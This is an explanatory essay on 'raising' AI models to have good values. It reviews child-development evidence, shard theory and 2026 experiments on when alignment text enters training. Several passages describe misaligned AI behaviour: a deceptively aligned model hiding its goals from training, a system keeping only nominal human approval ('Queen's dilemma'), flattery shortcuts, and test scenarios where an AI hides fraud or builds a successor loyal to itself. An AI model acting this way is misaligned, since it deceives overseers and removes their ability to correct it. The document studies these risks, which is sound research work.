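None of these outcomes is a value, though. The nearest thing the project measured was callous-unemotional traits, meaning a lack of guilt, empathy and concern for others. Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?* reports that at 12, children from the orphanages had more of these traits than children who had never lived in one, but children had not been randomly assigned to orphanages. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) reports that the randomized foster and usual-care groups did not differ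 in average scores. They did differ greatly in high scores, above a cut-off, and the effect was stronger in boys. Good care may therefore prevent some severe callousness, but the evidence is patchier than it is for attachment.

Another study followed 165 children who left Romanian institutions for adoptive homes in Britain. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports a step change at six months in an institution. Children who had spent less time there were largely unaffected, while those who had spent longer had more problems at every later age. *Do natural experiments have an important future* discusses whether such findings apply to milder, more common deprivation. They may not, because the Romanian children lacked almost everything a family provides.

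### What twins add

Twin studies ask how much the differences between ordinary homes matter. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the genes that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up together. If r is how strongly a trait correlates between twins, the simplest estimates are

genes = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)

shared upbringing = 2 × (r for fraternal twins) − r for identical twins

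Suppose the correlations for some personality trait are 0.46 for identical twins and 0.24 for fraternal twins. Genes then account for 44% of the variation and shared upbringing for 2%. The remaining 54% comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including different friends, chance events and measurement error.

These numbers are fairly typical for personality. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies, covering more than 14 million pairs and thousands of traits. On average, genes accounted for about half of the variation and shared upbringing for about 17%. Antisocial behaviour is closer to values, and a 2002 review by Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman attributed 16% of its variation to shared upbringing. Parents appear to have more influence on religion, at least for a while. In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult twins how religious they were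 and how religious they had been growing up. Shared upbringing explained about 56% of the variation in childhood religiousness but only 18% in adulthood.

The twin and orphanage results are compatible, despite appearances, because the studies measure different things. In a town where every family speaks Hungarian, children learn the language from their upbringing, but upbringing explains none of the variation in their first language because they all learn the same one. For the same reason, twin studies can't detect the effect of anything that nearly all homes provide, such as an adult who comes when a baby cries. The Bucharest trial compared children who got this care early with children who got much less of it.

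The first premise therefore holds in a limited form. A child needs adequate care to develop normally, but within the ordinary range, how parents raise a child seems to shape character less than they tend to think. Children are also born with human brains, which probably helps very different homes produce similar people, but engineers who hope to raise a machine can't count on that help.

### A chess program in a loving home

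Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motives, thinks the second premise hides most of the difficulty. In an online debate about giving an AI a human-like childhood, he first argued that a rock raised in a loving family would just sit there. When his opponent objected that a rock isn't an AI, Byrnes turned to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. He imagined the program wandering around the family's house until it found a chess set, then playing itself day and night for ten years. It would have the same surroundings as a child but learn only which board positions are good.

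A learner learns nothing from its surroundings unless it has some way of turning them into rewards or errors. Most children play with others because they want to, and Byrnes argues that this desire comes from their brains. A machine built without such drives won't have a human childhood, whatever home it is raised in. If engineers do include them, the machine's values will come in large part from what the engineers built.

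A network that learns to predict video of family life would learn more than AlphaZero, but still not what a child learns. When the mother says "How are", it would finish her question, because the rest of the question is what usually comes next. It would learn when other people say they are hungry, but if its builders gave it a hunger signal of its own, it would learn to ignore that signal, because its own hunger doesn't help it predict what other people will do.

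Byrnes's opponent proposed letting several language models talk to one another while each trains on related texts. A model that lied would lose partners whose information it needed, which would give the models a reason to be honest. Byrnes answered that he had known sociopaths who communicated more than most people. The proposal has another weakness. A model that is honest only because it needs information from others loses its reason to be honest once it can manage without them.

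Another reply is that children absorb much of their culture by immersion, without being rewarded for it. If everyone around a machine were kind, it might come to treat kindness as normal. Byrnes objects that people in every culture know they could be mean or dishonest, so they choose whether to be kind according to what they want. This is a good objection for a child but a weaker one for a language model, which copies the patterns in its data without needing a motive. Byrnes doesn't dismiss the idea that a machine trained on enough observations of children would behave like a child, but he considers this imitation rather than a childhood.

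### Giving robots a reason to care

Some roboticists accept that a machine needs social drives and try to supply them. *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati gave their robot Kismet infant-like responses to encourage people to interact with it as caregivers do. It also remarks that AI researchers borrow from child development but seldom examine parenting. But even excellent parenting could only influence a robot that was able to respond to it.

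Hamburg, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *A Marr-Inspired Framework for Raising "Good" Robots*, propose building in prosocial goals, such as comforting others, and letting them develop in stages. They tried this on simulated rats. As pups, the rats huddle in one of two groups and form a bond with it. A signal that stands for the heat produced by their baby fat fades over time, and when it falls below a threshold, the rats become adults and can comfort others in distress. The software then sets

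preference for hearing happy squeaks from a group = strength of the early bond with that group

The adults act to bring what they hear closer to what they prefer. They put more effort into comforting the group they had bonded with. When the researchers removed the early bonds, the adults comforted both groups equally.

Early experience clearly shaped later behaviour in this simulation, but only because the researchers wrote an equation that carried its effects forward. The result therefore supports Byrnes's view that the builder has to supply the connection between the two. It also shows a risk, since simulated rats with an upbringing learned to favour their own group and were less fair than rats without one.

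AI Horizons Institute's *Neuro- and Developmental- Inspired AI White Paper* proposes giving a model values through both a built-in part and a parent. The built-in part would imitate the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region behind the forehead that helps people restrain themselves, and would suppress behaviour that breaks social norms. The institute argues that this part won't be enough by itself, because monkeys raised in isolation have normal brains at birth but grow up unable to live with other monkeys. So existing language models would act as "surrogate parents", talking with the young model while it is "awake". During "sleep", the young model would turn its memories of these conversations into general knowledge. The proposal has no results yet, and the institute itself considers the values of today's models a later addition, which makes it doubtful that they would be good parents.

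### Raising a language model on its own life story

Aydin and colleagues want to change only the training text. They argue that a model trained on ordinary data, which comes from millions of authors, becomes a mixture of all of them. In model raising, the text would present everything as the experience of a single narrator. Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for instance, the narrator would mention that it was reading the book today. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talked about looking after the land. Lessons on honesty would begin with simple definitions, go on to historical cases of corruption, and end with hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

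Aydin and colleagues expect the narrator to become a hub that connects the model's knowledge and skills with its values. If the model learned chemistry as something a decent person studied, that chemistry might be harder to use for harm. An existing model would rewrite the text, since there is too much to rewrite by hand, and it would work where malicious users couldn't reach it. Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, and they accept that their method may not solve the problem alone and that customers may prefer a base model that adapts easily to any role.

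This plan avoids much of Byrnes's objection because a text predictor can learn what the narrator would do without having a child's drives. But predicting a good character may not be the same as having good values. Ordinary pretraining also does nothing special to make the model identify with the narrator. It trains the model to predict the grandfather's lines in a conversation as well as the narrator's, and a swindler's lines in a story about one.

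The content of the lessons matters too. In one sample text, the grandfather says that if you are kind to others, they will be kind to you. A model could learn from this to be kind whenever it expects something in return. The evidence for teaching the lessons in a deliberate order is weak. Sorting text from simple to complex has done little for large models' abilities, although nobody has shown that the same is true of values.

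Drechsler and Plump point out another problem, which is that model raising leaves open how to find out what the model has learned. They propose adding explicit rules that a computer can check. Each rule has a priority, for example 100 for protecting life, 50 for telling the truth and 40 for privacy. To choose between two actions, the program finds the highest priority at which they differ and picks the action with fewer violations there. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, telling the truth breaks the rule about life, while lying breaks only the rule about truth. The program therefore picks the lie, although nobody wrote an exception for attackers, and still records it as a violation.

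If two actions break the same rules, the program reports that it can't decide, which shows the teachers where they need to add a lesson or a rule. This makes the priorities open to inspection, but each situation has to be labelled before the program receives it. The program can't work out whether a piece of advice is manipulative. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge this limit, which is serious because learning to recognize manipulation is much of the purpose of a moral education.

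### Whether early values last

The evidence from people on the third premise is mixed. The benefits of foster care in Bucharest lasted into late adolescence, though early placement may have led to other good experiences that helped sustain them. Within the foster group, children placed earlier did better at first, but by 16 this advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Stability mattered more by then, and children who had stayed with the same family scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the combined measure of mind, brain and body. All the foster children were placed before the age of three, so the study can't show what a much later start would have done.

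Later help may also make a difference. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* links therapy and special schooling to better progress among the Romanian children adopted in Britain, even after allowing for how long they had spent in institutions, though the help was not assigned at random.

For machines, the answer depends on how much the course of training affects the finished system, which is called path dependence. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger considered what path dependence implies for deceptive alignment, an especially worrying outcome. A deceptively aligned model has a goal its developers didn't intend, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training won't change it before it can pursue that goal.

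If path dependence is high, it matters whether the model forms its goals before or after it understands its own situation. Early in training it may have only rough goals, such as pleasing whoever grades it, and training might correct these while the model still understands little. But the model might first work out that it is in training and that bad behaviour would get it changed. It would then behave well whatever its goals were, so training would have no mistakes to work from and the goals would go uncorrected. An early moral education is meant to get the goals right before that happens.

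Hubinger compared the models that training might favour if path dependence is low. A model that shares human values has to store those complicated values, and one that defers to people needs a reliable way to find out what they want. A deceptive model can have almost any simple long-term goal, because it can work out from that goal that it should behave well for now. A bias towards simple solutions would therefore favour deception, although a bias towards fast ones would count against it, since a deceptive model has to repeat this reasoning whenever it acts.

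Hubinger thought deceptive alignment likely by default whether path dependence is high or low. But an upbringing has a much better chance of preventing it when path dependence is high, though high path dependence would also preserve the results of a bad upbringing.

### When a simpler rule wins

A model can also end up with the wrong values without deceiving anyone. Suppose developers write thousands of pages of guidance that describe exactly how a good assistant behaves. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training may still settle on a shortcut that agrees with nearly all of the guidance. A rule such as "tell people what they want to hear" is much simpler than real values, which involve many exceptions and fine distinctions.

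Their formula for the cost of a solution, n × loss + c × ln n, gives an idea of how long a shortcut could survive. Suppose the right values have a complexity, c, 500 higher than the shortcut's, and the shortcut's average loss is only 0.001 higher because it seldom gives a wrong answer. An ideal learner will favour the shortcut until

n ÷ ln n = 500 ÷ 0.001 = 500,000

which takes about 7.9 million examples. If the cases that expose the shortcut are ten times rarer, it takes about 92 million. Hard moral cases should therefore be common in the training data, even if they are rare in life. Aydin and colleagues would put them at the end. That order makes no difference to an ideal learner, but in a network with high path dependence it gives the shortcut a long time to become established.

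A model that has learned the right values could still lose some of them when developers compress it. They often do this so that the finished model can run on a phone or robot, for example by removing some of its connections. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity, which could make the model return to a shortcut in place of the right values.

### Shard theory

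Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, puts much more weight on what a learner does early. They describe a person's values as a collection of "shards", learned tendencies that become active in particular situations. When a baby happens to taste juice, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the taste, such as reaching for a pouch it can see. In time the baby wants juice and plans how to get it. It doesn't come to want reward itself, because the reward only strengthened the tendencies that were active at the time.

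Once the first shards exist, they influence what the learner does next, and so which tendencies get rewarded later. They can also lead the learner to avoid experiences that would change its values. For example, a person who loves their family may refuse to try heroin because they can foresee that it would change what they want. On this view, developers should reward a few good tendencies while a system is still simple, because these will then help steer the rest of its development.

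A jar of balls shows how early rewards can have a large effect. The jar starts with one white ball for sharing and one black ball for grabbing. At each step the learner draws a ball, acts accordingly, gets a reward, and returns the ball with another of the same colour. If the first draw is white, the learner will share two thirds of the time in the long run, on average. If the first three are white, it will share four fifths of the time. But after 100 draws split evenly, one more white draw raises the chance of sharing only from 50% to 50.5%.

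This depends on both actions earning the same reward. If grabbing adds two black balls while sharing adds one white one, the learner will end up grabbing almost every time, however generously it began. Early tendencies are safest where later training neither rewards nor penalises them, as with the networks that kept an early solution only while the later data didn't favour another. A model's early training in honesty would be at risk if later training rewarded it for flattering users.

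Shard theory also fits some kinds of training better than others. In reinforcement learning, a system's actions affect what it experiences, so an early tendency can influence what it learns later. During pretraining, a language model can't choose its text, so it can't avoid a bad influence the way a person can avoid heroin. Self-protection can also be undesirable, because a deceptively aligned model protects its early goals from change too. Developers would therefore have to be sure that the first shards were good.

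### Outgrowing the teacher

The fourth premise is the hardest to test because it concerns systems more capable than the people who raise them. Minai supports teaching values in stages, and gives the example of a child who learns to avoid tantrums and becomes a more responsible adult. But he expects advanced machines to out-think people and to keep learning for longer than a human lifetime. Any "factory settings" for good behaviour could wear away as the machine gained experience, or the machine could remove them deliberately. He thinks developers should aim only for behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all of the time, and warns that even this could fail under stress or bad influence.

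Many people become cleverer than their parents and keep their parents' values, so greater ability doesn't have to undo an upbringing. But children remain weaker than adults and dependent on them for years, so they have time to absorb what they are taught. They also share their parents' social instincts. A machine might have neither advantage. Its abilities could increase sharply between one lesson and the next, and its teachers might no longer be able to tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

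Some lessons are also true only while the pupil is less able than the teacher. A young system may learn to defer to people because they usually know better, and later find that they no longer do. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call one possible result the Queen's dilemma. A system that has noticed that people decide much worse than it does might keep asking for their approval, as a government asks for a monarch's, while leaving them no real say. It could do this without breaking any rule it had learned about respecting human decisions. Teachers would need to give it a reason to defer that doesn't depend on people being right more often.

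Model raising as Aydin and colleagues describe it would not test whether a model's values can survive a gain in ability, because they expect the student to end up about as knowledgeable and skilled as its teacher. Researchers could begin to test this on a small scale by raising such a student, then training it on mathematics or programming until it clearly surpassed its teacher. If it still behaved well in situations where neither its lessons nor its later rewards favoured good behaviour, that would be some evidence that its values can survive such a gain.

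## Experiments on when values enter training

When Aydin and colleagues proposed model raising, they suspected that it might already be too late to align a model deeply by the time post-training starts. In 2026 several groups tested versions of this idea by adding text about good behaviour at different points in a language model's training and comparing the finished models.

### Separating the data from its timing

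Such experiments can test whether the added text changes the finished model and whether its timing matters. Suppose engineers have a million stories about honest assistants. They train one model without the stories, one with the stories spread through pretraining, and one with all the stories at the end. If the first model lies in 40% of tests and the other two in 10%, the stories matter but their timing doesn't. If the rates are 40%, 10% and 30%, both the stories and their timing matter.

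Comparing a model that sees the stories early in training with one that sees them late is fair only if both get the same stories and the same post-training. If the late model gets a tenth as many stories, a difference between the models could come from the number of stories rather than their timing. The language-model experiments on primacy bias had this weakness.

### How pretraining could shape an assistant

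*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how pretraining might affect an assistant's values. To predict the next line of a novel or an online argument, a model has to work out what sort of person is speaking, so pretraining teaches it to imitate a great many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users read. If this is right, the Assistant gets many of its traits from characters in the pretraining text, including fictional AIs.

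The account explains some odd results. A model trained to put security flaws into code also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, so the training made a malicious character more likely. When researchers changed the training examples so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider change didn't appear. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin's answers. Descriptions of an assistant can therefore change how a model behaves as that assistant.

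In its strictest form, the account treats training as evidence about which character the Assistant is:

odds after = odds before × (chance that character A would give these answers ÷ chance that B would)

Suppose character A is always honest and character B is honest only when someone might check. Pretraining makes A four times as likely as B. If people could easily check every post-training example, both characters would give the same answers and the odds would stay at 4 to 1. If the examples include 20 honest answers, each of which B would have given only half the time, the odds rise by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Pretraining therefore matters most for situations about which post-training provides little evidence.

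The order of multiplication makes no difference, so this version of the account gives a reason to expect that value-related text matters, but no reason to expect that its timing does. Any effect of timing would have to come from the path dependence of real networks.

Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that ended just before the result of a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though the user was speaking, not the Assistant. Across many such messages, the pretrained model it came from typically gave both results about equal chances, so post-training had also changed how the model continued the user's text. They also expect that much longer post-training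 could make the account less accurate, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about AIs affects how it behaves as an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. One model got the ordinary text, and another got text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For two more, the researchers added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either well or badly when the stakes were high. These documents imitated news stories, research papers, film plots and other kinds of writing.

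The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, in the misaligned choice, to the AI's own goals. Tice and colleagues had written the added documents from 2,671 of these questions, which came from articles about AI safety. They wrote no documents from the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table gives the share of choices that were misaligned before post-training.

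| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect indifference more than bad values. The fall to 9% is much harder to dismiss, and the similar fall on the textbook questions shows that the model hadn't just memorized the right answers. But both sets of questions cover the same kinds of risk in the same format, so this is a limited test of how far the effect spreads.

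Tice and colleagues then gave all the models identical post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples, so the data did change the finished model. However, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply copy the AIs they read about.

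To study timing, the researchers trained some versions on the documents only in midtraining (roughly the last 9% of training before post-training) and others only in an extra stage after midtraining. Adding the documents late gave most of the benefit. After post-training, the model that had seen good examples throughout chose badly in 13.2% of cases, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the extra stage.

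The late models got about 500 million tokens of these documents, and the others got 5.5 billion. A document added late therefore had much more effect than one added early, at least on this test. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened with equal amounts, and a gap of two points between single training runs could easily be due to chance.

### Adding reinforcement learning

Midtraining takes much less compute to repeat than pretraining, so others could check the late version on a stronger model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

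On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and with either set the model behaved at least as well as the untreated copy. When the models worked as software agents, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped mainly by drawing the model's attention to questions of alignment. That would also explain why Tice and colleagues' bad examples led to a better finished model.

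Documents that explain the reasons for a model's rules may have more effect. Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of text discussing the rules they should follow and why, then fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour. Across four training runs, this substantially reduced misconduct by agents in situations unlike the training examples, and it worked better than fine-tuning on examples that spelled out the reasoning. OpenAI's models had no such fine-tuning to connect the documents to the assistant, which may be one reason the documents' effect faded.

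Neither experiment added the documents from the start. Other evidence suggests that even very late training can affect behaviour broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in subjects outside the training. This counts against the strong claim that values can't be taught after pretraining, though it leaves open whether teaching them earlier works better.

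### Starting safety lessons at different points

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety lessons entered training. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, three models switched from text free of harmful content to a mixture that included safety lessons. A fourth stayed on the harmless text throughout. The lessons included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and requests paired with refusals. In one version, harmful passages also contained a warning tag at random positions.

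The warning tag can also be used to make generated text safer. The model keeps ten possible continuations of a reply and estimates how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely and continues from the rest. Sam and colleagues compared this method with ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely. The table shows which starting points gave the safest replies.

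| When the researchers tested the models | Ordinary sampling | Guided method |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under deliberate attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The guided method works only if the model can tell when a passage is turning harmful. Models that had the tags from the beginning represented harmful and harmless text more distinctly, which is consistent with their better results under this method. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and the world, but the experiment doesn't test this.

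They acknowledge that a later start also means fewer lessons. The model that started at 60% had them for only 40% as long as the one that started immediately. It often did better anyway, so the number of lessons alone can't explain that result. But the best starting point could still be a compromise between having enough lessons and having them at the right time. The repeated measurements with ordinary sampling varied only the random choice of words, so they don't show how much the models would have differed by chance if they had been trained again.

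The lessons began at three different points but always continued until the end of pretraining, so the experiment tests whether having them early as well as late helps. Deciding where to put a fixed set of lessons would require a different comparison.

### Reflections from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. Three of the five people who proposed model raising took part in the experiment, which is the closest anyone has come to trying the idea. The researchers wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values an assistant should have. Another AI then wrote short first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents in the training data. Half of the selected text was harmful and half was harmless. If someone in a passage boasted of cheating a neighbour, the reflection might explain in a few sentences why its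 narrator objects. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the data.

The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One version got the reflections throughout, and another got the same ones only in midtraining. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers showed the second model the annotated documents again in midtraining but trained it to predict only the reflections. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens. A third version got the reflections at both times, and others got none.

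Post-training used 300,000 conversations in which the assistant also spoke in the voice of the reflections. The researchers then tested how well the models followed the constitution and what they chose in moral dilemmas unlike any in training. In one dilemma, an AI finds that someone has faked trial results for a life-saving drug. It can report the fraud, or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. The constitution favours honesty, and the researchers counted hiding the fraud as the risky choice.

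The models with early reflections did best on both tests. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the others favoured learning and creativity. Late reflections had little effect on how well a model followed the constitution and didn't improve its choices in the dilemmas. But they improved its resistance to harmful requests as much as early reflections did, or slightly more.

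The advantage of early reflections was larger in the main experiment than in a smaller one, as the table shows in percentage points.

| Comparison | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Early versus late, risk dilemmas | 4 | 19 |
| Early versus none, risk dilemmas | 2 | 18 |
| Early versus late, hard questions about the constitution | 7 | 14 |

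Judging by the first two rows, late reflections left the models one or two points worse on the dilemmas than no reflections. The growth from 4 to 19 points is the most striking result in this literature, because most effects of training history seem to shrink as models grow. However, it comes from comparing two sizes of experiment that differ in both the model and the amount of text, and the researchers don't report repeating the main runs with other random seeds.

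The size of the training steps also changed along with the timing. Engineers gradually shrink the steps during Minder and colleagues' midtraining, so the late reflections changed the weights less at a time. The reflections still taught the model to resist harmful requests, but the smaller steps might have made them too weak to alter its broader values. Training a version on the reflections late, but with full-sized steps, would help to settle this.

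### Connecting the assistant to its upbringing

Early reflections improved choices in the dilemmas only if post-training used answers in the same reflective voice. When the researchers kept the same questions but used ordinary answers, most of the advantage disappeared. They call this necessary connection persona binding. On the persona account, pretraining had created a good character, but post-training was still needed to select it.

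Another test shows that the assistant did inherit something from pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions where that article was relevant. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article 21% as often, on average, as it did after the full post-training, while the model without reflections never cited it. The first model must have learned of the article in pretraining and carried it over into its role as an assistant, though citing an article isn't the same as caring about what it says.

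The share of safety examples in post-training made little difference to the models' values. Minder and colleagues varied it from 0% to 60%, and the models with early reflections still scored higher on the constitution and the dilemmas at every level. More safety examples mainly improved resistance to harmful requests, and most of that improvement came from the first 5%.

### Why the timing results conflict

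Tice and colleagues found that late documents worked nearly as well as early ones. Sam and colleagues often found that a delayed start worked best, while Minder and colleagues found a large advantage for starting immediately. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things.

| Experiment | Added text | Same amount early and late? | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
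| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AIs | No, about a tenth as much late | Standard, aimed mostly at other risks |
| Sam and colleagues | Explanations of harm, refusals and, in one version, tags | No, less with a later start | Standard, with refusals |
| Minder and colleagues | First-person reflections | Yes | Matched to the reflections |

Differences between the tests probably explain much of why the results differ. Refusing a harmful request is a fairly specific habit, and late training taught it well in Minder and colleagues' experiment. Sam and colleagues mostly measured this kind of safety. Tice and colleagues used questions close to their added documents, and OpenAI found that the effect of such documents faded in less similar situations. The large advantage for early training appeared on unfamiliar dilemmas, where a model has to apply its values more broadly.

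The form of the text may also matter. In Minder and colleagues' smaller experiment, third-person reflections hardly improved how well the model followed the constitution. Tice and colleagues' documents were mostly *about* AIs, so the model may have learned facts about how AIs behave without developing a consistent character of its own. Their post-training also dealt mainly with people misusing a model, whereas the documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. If early documents need post-training on the same topics to have their full effect, this experiment may not have shown it.

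Scale is a weaker explanation. Minder and colleagues found little difference on the dilemmas in their smaller experiment, so an effect of timing might not show up in small models. But Tice and colleagues used a larger model than Minder and colleagues, with about as much text, and still found little benefit from starting early.

Together, the experiments strongly support the claim that value-related text in pretraining or midtraining can change the finished model. There is much less evidence that such text works better early. That claim depends mainly on Minder and colleagues' experiment, which has the best controls but appears not to have been repeated by anyone else.

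### Reverting to pretraining habits

Even if early values make no difference at first, they might last longer. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the habits they learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. They compare a model to springs joined end to end. When something pulls on them, a stiff spring stretches less than a soft one, and a large dataset acts like a stiff spring:

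size of dataset × change in how well the model fits it ≈ the same for every dataset

Tice and colleagues trained their models on about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in the main stage of post-training. By this rule, a small amount of further training would disturb what the models learned from the 4 billion tokens about 140 times as much as what they learned from the 550 billion.

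In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of negative ones. The more positive reviews a model had trained on, the faster its writing became negative. The change then slowed, as one would expect if the model had neared its original behavior. The initial change was faster in larger models and those with more pretraining.

They also saved copies of models at three points during fine-tuning. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy to imitate an earlier one was easier, as measured by the loss, than training the earlier copy to imitate the later one. Some differences were tiny, though, and the two directions used different text, so the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

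The theory treats the model as if it had trained on all its data together, so the order doesn't matter. A billion tokens of text about values would have an equally durable effect at the beginning or the end of training. Elasticity is therefore a reason to give values a larger share of the training data, but not by itself a reason to put them first.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, separated the effect of when a model sees data from the effect of how much it sees. They pretrained small language models on web text, post-trained them on text about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some models had also seen part of the music text during pretraining. When post-training continued until the models stopped improving, this early exposure made almost no difference to how well they predicted music text. But after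 the chemistry training, the models with early exposure had forgotten less of what they had learned about music.

Those models had seen more music text, so the researchers repeated the experiment with every model seeing the text once, split between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training, but better at it after the chemistry training. Testing only before the chemistry training would therefore have favored the split that did worse later. Tice and colleagues compared early and late documents immediately after post-training, so they could have missed a difference in how long the effects last.

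Minder and colleagues ran the same kind of test on values by training their finished models on 60,000 examples about chemistry. Every model became worse at following the constitution and made worse choices in the dilemmas, but those with early reflections still did better than the others. Early reflections did not clearly protect the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both values and refusals. For a developer who controls the later training, including such examples may matter more than when the model first learned the values.

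### Larger models and longer training

The largest model in the three timing experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and no model trained on more than 600 billion tokens, while leading models train on many trillions. OpenAI's test was closer to commercial practice, but it added documents only after pretraining. The models in all these experiments also had no body and no control over what data came next, so the results don't show whether embodied stages would make early values last longer.

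The most important gap in these experiments for current systems is reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues note that some developers now use about as much computing power for it as for pretraining, and say they don't know whether persona binding would survive it. Rewards can directly favour breaking a model's values, whereas chemistry lessons pull the model away from them only by accident. Researchers could test whether early values withstand that pressure by putting the early and late models through the same long course of reinforcement learning, with some rewards that favour dishonesty, and then repeating the dilemmas.
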